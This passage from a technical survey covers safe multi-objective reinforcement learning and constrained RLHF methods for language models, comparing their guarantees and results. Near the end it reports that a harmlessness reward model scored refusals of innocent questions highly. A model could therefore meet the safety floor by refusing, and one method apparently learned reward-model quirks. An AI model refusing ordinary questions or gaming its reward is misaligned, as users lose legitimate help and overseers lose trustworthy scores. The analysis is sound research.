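CoMOGA met all the limits and had the highest hypervolume on every task. LP3, the method that learns weights on the costs, did about as well with the four-legged robot but worse with the two-legged one. LP3 and PD-MORL, a multi-objective algorithm with added multipliers, each broke a limit on at least one task. CAPQL, another algorithm with added multipliers, met all the limits but did poorly on the single-robot navigation tasks.

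Kim and colleagues published these results as plots whose shaded bands show only a quarter of the standard deviation, so the runs varied more than they appear to. The hypervolume leaves out any weighting whose policy broke a limit, so it doesn't show how many weightings failed.

The most informative test removed one part of the method at a time on the legged robots. Costs became unstable when multipliers replaced the direct cost limits, so the direct limits account for the safety. When a weighted sum replaced the required improvements, the policies still met the limits but had a lower hypervolume, so the extra reward comes from avoiding conflicts.

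Training also worked best with weightings drawn evenly from the whole range, and performance collapsed when Kim and colleagues trained only on weightings that put all the weight on one objective. The maximum step size had less effect. Costs fluctuated more with larger steps, but on the four-legged robot the policy met the limits at all four sizes from 0.01 to 0.1.

Solving for the step takes about 0.01 seconds of an update that lasts roughly 10 seconds. On one navigation task, training took 17.5 hours, compared with 24 hours for LP3 and just under 17 for PD-MORL and CAPQL.

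The main drawback is a narrow choice of policies. A policy on the safe front can't improve on every objective at once, so CoMOGA tends to stop at the first point it reaches there. A user who cares only about deliveries might accept more noise, but CoMOGA lets quietness fall only in recovery steps. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policies may cover only a small part of the front.

### Alternating between objectives and limits

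CRPO alternates between improving one reward and repairing constraint violations. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) extends it to several objectives. The resulting algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Multi-Objective Policy Optimization (CR-MOPO), first estimates the policy's returns and costs. If no cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, it takes a step to improve the objectives and saves the policy as a candidate. Otherwise, it picks one cost that is too high and takes a step to reduce it.

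To combine the objectives, CR-MOPO looks for a step that does the most for the objective that gains least, with a penalty for moving away from the weighted average gradient $v_0$:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \min_i\ w_i\,g_i^{\top}\Delta-\frac{\psi_1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta-\frac{\psi_2}{2}\|\Delta-v_0\|^{2}.$$

The setting $\psi_1$ limits the change in behaviour, and $\psi_2$ sets how closely the step follows the user's weights. With the two gradients in the example above and $\psi_1 = 0$, the step still makes the robot noisier when $\psi_2 = 1$. When $\psi_2 = 0.1$, the step improves both objectives, but it gives quietness eleven times the weight of deliveries, although the user weighted them equally.

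The guarantee has the same gap as CoMOGA's: the final policy is close to optimal for some weighting, but not necessarily for the user's. Its expected cost exceeds each limit by at most a tolerance proportional to

$$\frac{n\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}\sqrt T}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^{2}$ is 10,000, so the bound is of little practical use unless the run is extremely long. The bound applies to a policy drawn at random from the saved candidates, but policies that CR-MOPO runs while repairing a constraint can exceed the limit by more.

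### Tests of CR-MOPO

Gu and colleagues built a set of simulated robot tasks with two or more objectives and a limit on cost per step. An earlier preprint by Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), also called *Safe and Balanced*, defines the costs. Most measure the effort of the robot's actions, and the half-cheetah's measures how far its head is from a target height. Exceeding a limit on these tasks therefore means wasted energy or bad posture, not a collision.

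CR-MOPO met the limits on the finished tasks, but in most of them it didn't start correcting violations until after the first 40 of the 500 epochs (rounds of training) in the preprint's settings. The results therefore show that the method can reach a safe policy, but they don't test whether it stays safe during training.

The comparison with LP3 used two tasks with a cost limit of 1.5. Both versions of the paper give approximate rewards, but they differ on which reward belongs to which objective.

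| Task | Objective | LP3 | CR-MOPO, 2025 version | CR-MOPO, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Moving | 250 | Over 600 | Over 800 |
| Walker | Height | 800 | Over 800 | Over 600 |
| Humanoid | Moving left | 400 | 600 | At least 400 |
| Humanoid | Moving forward | 300 | At least 400 | 600 |

The difference between the versions matters for the walker. CR-MOPO was much better at moving and no worse on height according to the later version, but according to the earlier one it may have gained speed by giving up height, which could just be a different trade-off. The humanoid results favour CR-MOPO in both versions.

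Gu and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to their policies going right up to the limit, while LP3's stay further from it. They recommend a stricter threshold for anyone who wants more room for error.

They also tested a "soft" version, which keeps the limit but adds low cost as another objective. On a half-cheetah task with a very tight limit of 0.005, both versions earned higher rewards and controlled costs better than CRPO, which had to use the sum of the objectives. The soft version did best. An agent that trains right at the limit must repeatedly stop to repair violations, and the extra objective keeps it further from the limit. This brings back a cost weight, but a harmless one, since the separate limit still triggers a correction if the weight is too low.

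On two single-reward tasks with a speed limit, CR-MOPO also stayed within the limit and earned more reward than two established safe methods, PCPO and P3O. P3O exceeded the limit on the half-cheetah task.

### Learning from recordings

If exploration is too dangerous, an agent can learn from recorded data instead. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) were the first to prove that constrained multi-objective learning from such data can be efficient without assuming that the data covers every relevant situation. Their method, Pessimistic Dual Iteration (PEDI), adjusts multipliers to enforce the constraint and uses pessimistic estimates wherever the data leaves uncertainty. In general, a pessimistic agent lowers its estimates for actions with few recordings, so it doesn't choose an action merely because a handful of recordings happened to go well.

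CSTRL estimates rewards optimistically because it can try an uncertain action and learn from the result. PEDI can't collect more data, so optimism would only make it overrate whatever is most uncertain.

Wu and colleagues bound both the loss of reward and the constraint violation for any dataset, and work out the case where the value functions are linear in known features. Such bounds still hold when the data is poor, but they are weaker. If the dataset contains no safe behaviour, no algorithm can reliably learn safe behaviour from it.

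Proofs that cover more general function approximators, such as neural networks, have so far required stronger assumptions about the data. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) gives such a proof for a single reward. It drops a strict condition on the function approximator that earlier proofs needed, but still assumes that the recordings adequately cover the situations that matter. That assumption may well fail for a warehouse owner who has recordings from only one cautious driver.

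### Which policies are safe, and what it costs

The guarantees differ in which policies they cover and when the user has to supply the weights.

| Method | Guarantee on cost | Policies covered | When the weights are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTRL | No violation, with high probability | Every policy run, and the final one | Before exploring |
| PF-CSTRL | No violation, with high probability | Every policy run, and the final one | After exploring |
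| CoMOGA | Average violation shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ | Policies that nearly met the limits in training | After training |
| CR-MOPO | Expected violation shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ | The final policy | Before training |
| PEDI | Bounded violation, for any dataset | The final policy | Before training |

The methods in the first two rows require a known safe policy with known costs. The guarantees for CoMOGA and CR-MOPO apply to small problems with finitely many states, and their neural-network versions are supported only by experiments.

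The methods also differ in when they lose reward and which users are affected. CSTRL loses most at the start, when the robot in the example runs C two-thirds of the time, and the loss shrinks as the robot collects data. With CoMOGA, users with one-sided preferences lose reward, perhaps permanently, because the policies they want can lie outside the part of the front it covers. With CR-MOPO, a user can lose reward when the algorithm changes the balance between objectives to resolve a conflict. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues measured how much reward a user loses by entering the wrong weights.

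For a preference-conditioned policy such as CoMOGA's, an engineer can at least check safety before deployment. Because the cost limit is the same for every user, the engineer only needs to run the policy over a fine grid of weightings and record the highest average cost. If some weightings fail, the engineer can block them and give users who have those preferences the nearest weighting that passes. The inequality at the start of this section bounds how much these users lose from the substitution, provided the policy is close to the best for the weights it receives. The weights must also stay fixed for the whole episode, because switching between weightings can break the limit even when each is safe on its own.

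## Uncertain preferences and constraints in language-model training

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of one. The usual way to fit such a model to people's wishes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model to earn a high score:

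$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises drifting from a reference model, usually the same model before this training, because maximising the score alone tends to make the text worse.

Developers want responses to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals often conflict. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how often they conflict on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. They took responses from a model trained for neither goal and scored them with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The reward models ranked two responses in the same order only 26 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

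Asking people which response is better overall hides this conflict. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) notes that people find it easier to compare responses on one objective at a time. Developers can therefore train a separate reward model for each objective, but they still don't know how a given user would weigh the objectives.

### Training on the weights the model serves worst

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains a single preference-conditioned language model. The user writes the weight of each objective into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and a fixed message explains what the objectives mean.

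Training such a model requires a choice of weightings to practise on. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from the company Anthropic. The one concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness and the worst for humour against helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which generates weights that sum to one and has a parameter $\alpha_i$ for each objective. If every parameter is 1, all weightings are equally likely. Raising one parameter shifts the draws towards that objective, and raising all of them concentrates the draws around the middle. The training problem is a form of maximin over distributions of weights:

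$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_i w_iJ_i\big(\pi(\cdot|w)\big)\Big].$$

The algorithm starts with every parameter at 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts from the current distribution, generate responses, and score them on every objective. Replace each score with its approximate rank in the batch, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate, and take the weighted sum $R_j$ for each response.
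2. Multiply each $\alpha_i$ by $\exp(-\eta_\alpha\hat g_i)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size and $\hat g_i$ is the batch average of $(R_j-\bar R)\,(\ln w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\ln w_i])$.
3. Draw weights for 64 prompts from the updated distribution, generate responses, and update the language model to increase the weighted reward.

If responses with a high weight on harmlessness score below the batch average, $\hat g_i$ for harmlessness is negative. The harmlessness parameter then grows, and the model trains more often with such weights.

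The adversary, though, picks weights that produce low scores rather than large regret. Suppose the best achievable outcomes on two objectives are (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). A perfect model scores 10 when all the weight is on one objective and only 6 when the weights are equal, so the adversary would keep choosing equal weights even though the model has no room to improve there.

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and compared MAESTRO with four other methods. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train one model per objective and average their parameters. Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt and learns by imitation. Panacea builds the objectives' weights into the network and trains on a fixed distribution of them. The table gives each method's weighted reward at the one of 11 weightings where it performed worst, averaged over five seeds. The first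 two columns of results and the training time are for BeaverTails, and the third column of results is for summarising Reddit posts.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summary | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 | At least 18.8 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 | 20.4 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 | 18.5 |
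| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 20.1 |

MAESTRO was clearly best on BeaverTails, and its Pareto front on HH-RLHF was the best or close to it. It ranked fourth of five on summarisation, where the two objectives hardly conflict, so the adversary had little to find. On the first task, MAESTRO also matched or beat separate models trained for each of the 11 weightings, which took 102 GPU hours to train.

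The protection covers only the weights, because MAESTRO sets no threshold on harm. Lee and colleagues asked the trained model which animals one can hunt for fun. It listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, also advised checking local laws and getting a licence when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. A user can therefore switch off the harmlessness objective by writing "0% harmless", and MAESTRO, like the earlier worst-case criteria without a threshold, does nothing to prevent this.

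### Choosing the weights while generating text

MAESTRO relies on users to state their weights. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) assume that users will not state them, and they look for a compromise during generation. Their method, RMOD, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a value function for each objective to predict the final score from an unfinished response.

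RMOD writes a response in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. For each block, the language model proposes 16 candidates, and the value functions predict each candidate's final score $V_i(z)$ on every objective. RMOD then finds the least favourable weights,

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\ \log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i w_iV_i(z)\Big)\Big],$$

and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score. A small λ gives nearly equal weights, while a large one puts most of the weight on the objective that is doing worst.

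Suppose three equally likely candidates have predicted helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 6). Equal weights select the first. With λ = 1, RMOD lowers the weight on helpfulness to 0.31 and selects the second. If the developer required a harmlessness score of at least 6, only the third would qualify, but RMOD has no such threshold either.

On HH-RLHF, Son and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each objective separately and counted a win if a response's result on its worse objective beat the corresponding result for the unmodified model, Gemma-2-2B. RMOD won 59.1 per cent of the time and the same procedure with equal weights won 57.6 per cent, so solving for the weights added little by this measure. On the reward models' scores, RMOD's advantage over rival methods reached 20 per cent. With up to ten objectives, RMOD still outperformed equal weights, although both did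 worse as the number of objectives grew.

Solving for the weights adds little time. RMOD needed 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, against 3.14 for block-by-block selection with given weights. But ordinary generation took 0.32 seconds, so both methods are about ten times slower. Son and colleagues also trained a model to imitate RMOD's responses. This model ran at ordinary speed and won 57.9 per cent of the time.

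### A floor for a protected group

Dai and colleagues brought thresholds into RLHF in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and uses Lagrangian relaxation to keep the average cost at or below zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) handles the trade-off between reward and cost during generation, with the model frozen. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) still trains the model but avoids updating the multiplier during training. It first finds the best multiplier by minimising a smooth convex function, then trains the language model once.

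This shortcut works because the penalty for leaving the reference model rules out ties, as Park and colleagues' entropy term does. For a reward $r_1$, a constrained reward $r_2$ and a multiplier $m$, the highest-scoring policy is

$$\pi_m(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+m\,r_2(x,y)}{\eta}\right).$$

The right multiplier therefore gives the right policy, as far as a neural network can represent it.

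Latham and Moharrami use the same formula, with $r_1$ as the benefit to a target population and $r_2$ as the welfare of a protected group. The group's average welfare must be at least $J_{\min}$. Raising the multiplier $m$ never lowers the group's welfare, so a one-dimensional search can find $m$. Both rewards are estimates, which makes the problem difficult.

An example shows how errors in them affect the multiplier. Suppose a model has only one prompt and two possible responses. The first response gives the population a reward of 1 and the group a reward of 0, and the second does the reverse. The reference model gives each response half the time, η is 1, and the group's floor is 0.5. With the correct multiplier, which is 1, the model keeps giving each response half the time.

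If the population estimate for the first response is too high, at 1.2, the multiplier rises to 1.2, which cancels the error and leaves the policy unchanged. If the population estimate is right but the group estimate for the first response is 0.1 instead of 0, the multiplier falls to 0.86. The model then uses the second response only 44 per cent of the time, and the group's true welfare is 0.44, below the floor.

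Latham and Moharrami prove a general version. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ bound the errors in the two estimated rewards, and let $R$ be the upper limit of the search for the multiplier. With high probability, after $T$ steps,

$$\text{violation}\le\varepsilon_2+\frac{LR}{T+1},\qquad \text{loss}\le\min\!\Big(2\varepsilon_1,\frac{\varepsilon_1^{2}}{2\eta}\Big)+R\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where $L$ is a smoothness constant. Errors about the population cost only reward, and small ones cost very little. Errors about the group can break the floor, and they also cost reward in proportion to $R$.

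A conservative version of the algorithm removes the violation by raising the floor by $\varepsilon_2$. In the example, an allowance of 0.1 makes the model use the second response 56 per cent of the time, which lifts the group's welfare to 0.56 and lowers the population's benefit from 0.5 to 0.44. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets the raised floor, it returns nothing. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Latham and Moharrami wrote that their main algorithm ensures the constraint holds. In the September revision, they claim only that the main algorithm bounds the violation, and say that the conservative version ensures the constraint holds.

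The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so individual responses can still be bad for the group. It also requires both true rewards to be weighted sums of known features. In that case, $\varepsilon_2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Otherwise, part of the error may remain however many comparisons people make.

Their experiment used about 74,000 pairs of responses with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and no protected group. The policy chose between the two recorded responses to each prompt. It maximised safety with a floor on helpfulness, set 70 per cent of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest possible. The average shortfall fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006, and to zero on test prompts, while the safety score improved from −1.90 to −1.60. The same reward models that guided the policy produced these scores,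 so the test shows that the search for the multiplier works but doesn't show that the responses were helpful enough. The theory doesn't show this either, because the fitted parameters were so large that the main error bound limits $\varepsilon_2$ only to 232, about a thousand times the original shortfall.

Comparisons alone also can't establish whether a model meets the floor, because they show only differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score changes no comparison, but it can lift the average above the floor. Developers therefore have to fix the zero of the scale another way, or define the floor relative to the reference model's average.

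### Floors on win rates

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) set floors on preference probabilities, a scale that comparisons determine. Their method, MOPO, trains on recorded comparisons without a reward model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the model's responses to those of a baseline policy on a primary objective, while keeping that probability above a floor on each of the other objectives. For example, a developer could require that people judge the model's response safer than the baseline's at least 60 per cent of the time. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that such floors are easier to interpret than weights, since it is hard to say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means.

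In MOPO, estimates for the primary objective only have to rank responses correctly, but for the other objectives the estimated values themselves matter, because an overestimate lets the model fall below the floor. MOPO therefore applies each floor to a lower bound, computed by reweighting the data towards responses that do badly, up to a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, with an estimated win rate of 65 per cent and a limit of 0.02, the lower bound is about 55 per cent, which is below a floor of 60 per cent. The model would need an estimated win rate of about 69 per cent to meet that floor. However, the developer chooses the divergence limit, so the lower bound has no stated probability of being correct.

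Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on five language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They varied the floors and obtained a range of trade-offs that outperformed the rival methods on all objectives at once.

### Testing the limit before release

Safe RLHF gives no probability that the finished model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts and train the language model on the rest under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to be at most τ. They then run the trained model on the $n$ reserved prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

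$$\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above τ, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With a standard deviation of 5 and a δ of 0.1, the mean cost has to be 0.10 below τ to pass with 4,000 reserved prompts, and 0.64 below with 100.

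The algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, provided the average cost in the test is roughly normally distributed and users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The probability that a released model is unsafe can be higher than δ. If training produced only unsafe models, few would pass the test, but all that passed would be unsafe. The bound also fails if a developer keeps training new models until one passes. With a δ of 0.1, the probability of an unsafe model passing in ten independent attempts could be up to 65 per cent.

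In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a δ of 0.1, every candidate passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. This is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't show that the method is much safer than promised, because 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. Chittepu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

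HC-RLHF was more cautious than Safe RLHF but showed no loss of helpfulness. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged its responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 per cent of cases and less helpful in 30 per cent. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29 per cent. A stricter constraint can't raise the best achievable value of the training objective, so the gain in helpfulness probably reflects how the training runs went. Extra caution could still reduce helpfulness.

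An average can also hide rare, severe harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. Their method, RAD, lines up the two distributions from the lowest cost to the highest, and requires the total improvement to reach a minimum κ:

$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

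where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses doesn't exceed. This counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. A model whose costs are 3 lower over the first 90 per cent of the distribution and 20 higher over the worst 10 per cent would score 2.7, although its worst responses had become much worse. Putting more weight on the high-cost end reduces this problem, and RAD lets the developer choose the weighting. In tests, its responses were less harmful than those of Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and about as helpful.

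Two other methods deal with weaknesses of the training process. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier, whose guarantees hold only on average over training, with a fixed-weight penalty proportional to the size of the constraint violation. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses violations during training, which matter if real users see the model while it learns.

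### A limit on a learned score

A constraint on a learned cost limits a network's estimate of harm, which can differ from the actual harm. HC-RLHF's final test uses new prompts but the same cost model as training. Training favours responses with a low predicted cost, including harmful ones whose cost the model underestimates, so the test can't detect them. The confidence level δ accounts for random variation in the sampled prompts, not for errors in the cost model.

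HC-RLHF's threshold is also on a cost scale with no meaningful zero. Safe RLHF gives zero a meaning by training its cost model with extra terms that push harmful responses to higher costs and harmless ones to lower costs. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out and trained the cost model on comparisons alone. Subtracting 5 from every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a failed test into a pass. GPT-4's judgements don't depend on the cost model, so they are better evidence that HC-RLHF reduced harm relative to Safe RLHF, but they don't show that either model's harm is below an absolute limit.

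Lee and colleagues found that a widely used harmlessness reward model gave high scores on HH-RLHF to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, not used in training, gave the same refusals low scores. A language model could thus meet a minimum score from the first reward model by refusing to answer, which would make it less helpful without making anyone safer.

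Re-scoring responses with independent reward models can catch such faults with little extra computation. When Lee and colleagues did this, MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods, but Rewards-in-Context scored far worse than it had under the original reward models, which suggests that it had learned their quirks. The check can miss faults that the original and independent models share, as they might if their developers used similar data.

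Some methods avoid reward models. MOPO works directly with recorded comparisons. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses human feedback to estimate how small changes to the policy affect helpfulness and harm. People also judge whether responses are safe in absolute terms, which gives the limit on harm a fixed zero point. Avoiding a reward model removes the errors it would introduce, but not errors in the human judgements.

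A developer can also have people label a random sample of the finished model's responses. If none of 300 responses is harmful, the rate of harmful responses is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the cost model predicts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 responses, none of them labelled harmful. Either result would apply only to prompts like those in the sample, and users who want harmful answers will try other prompts.
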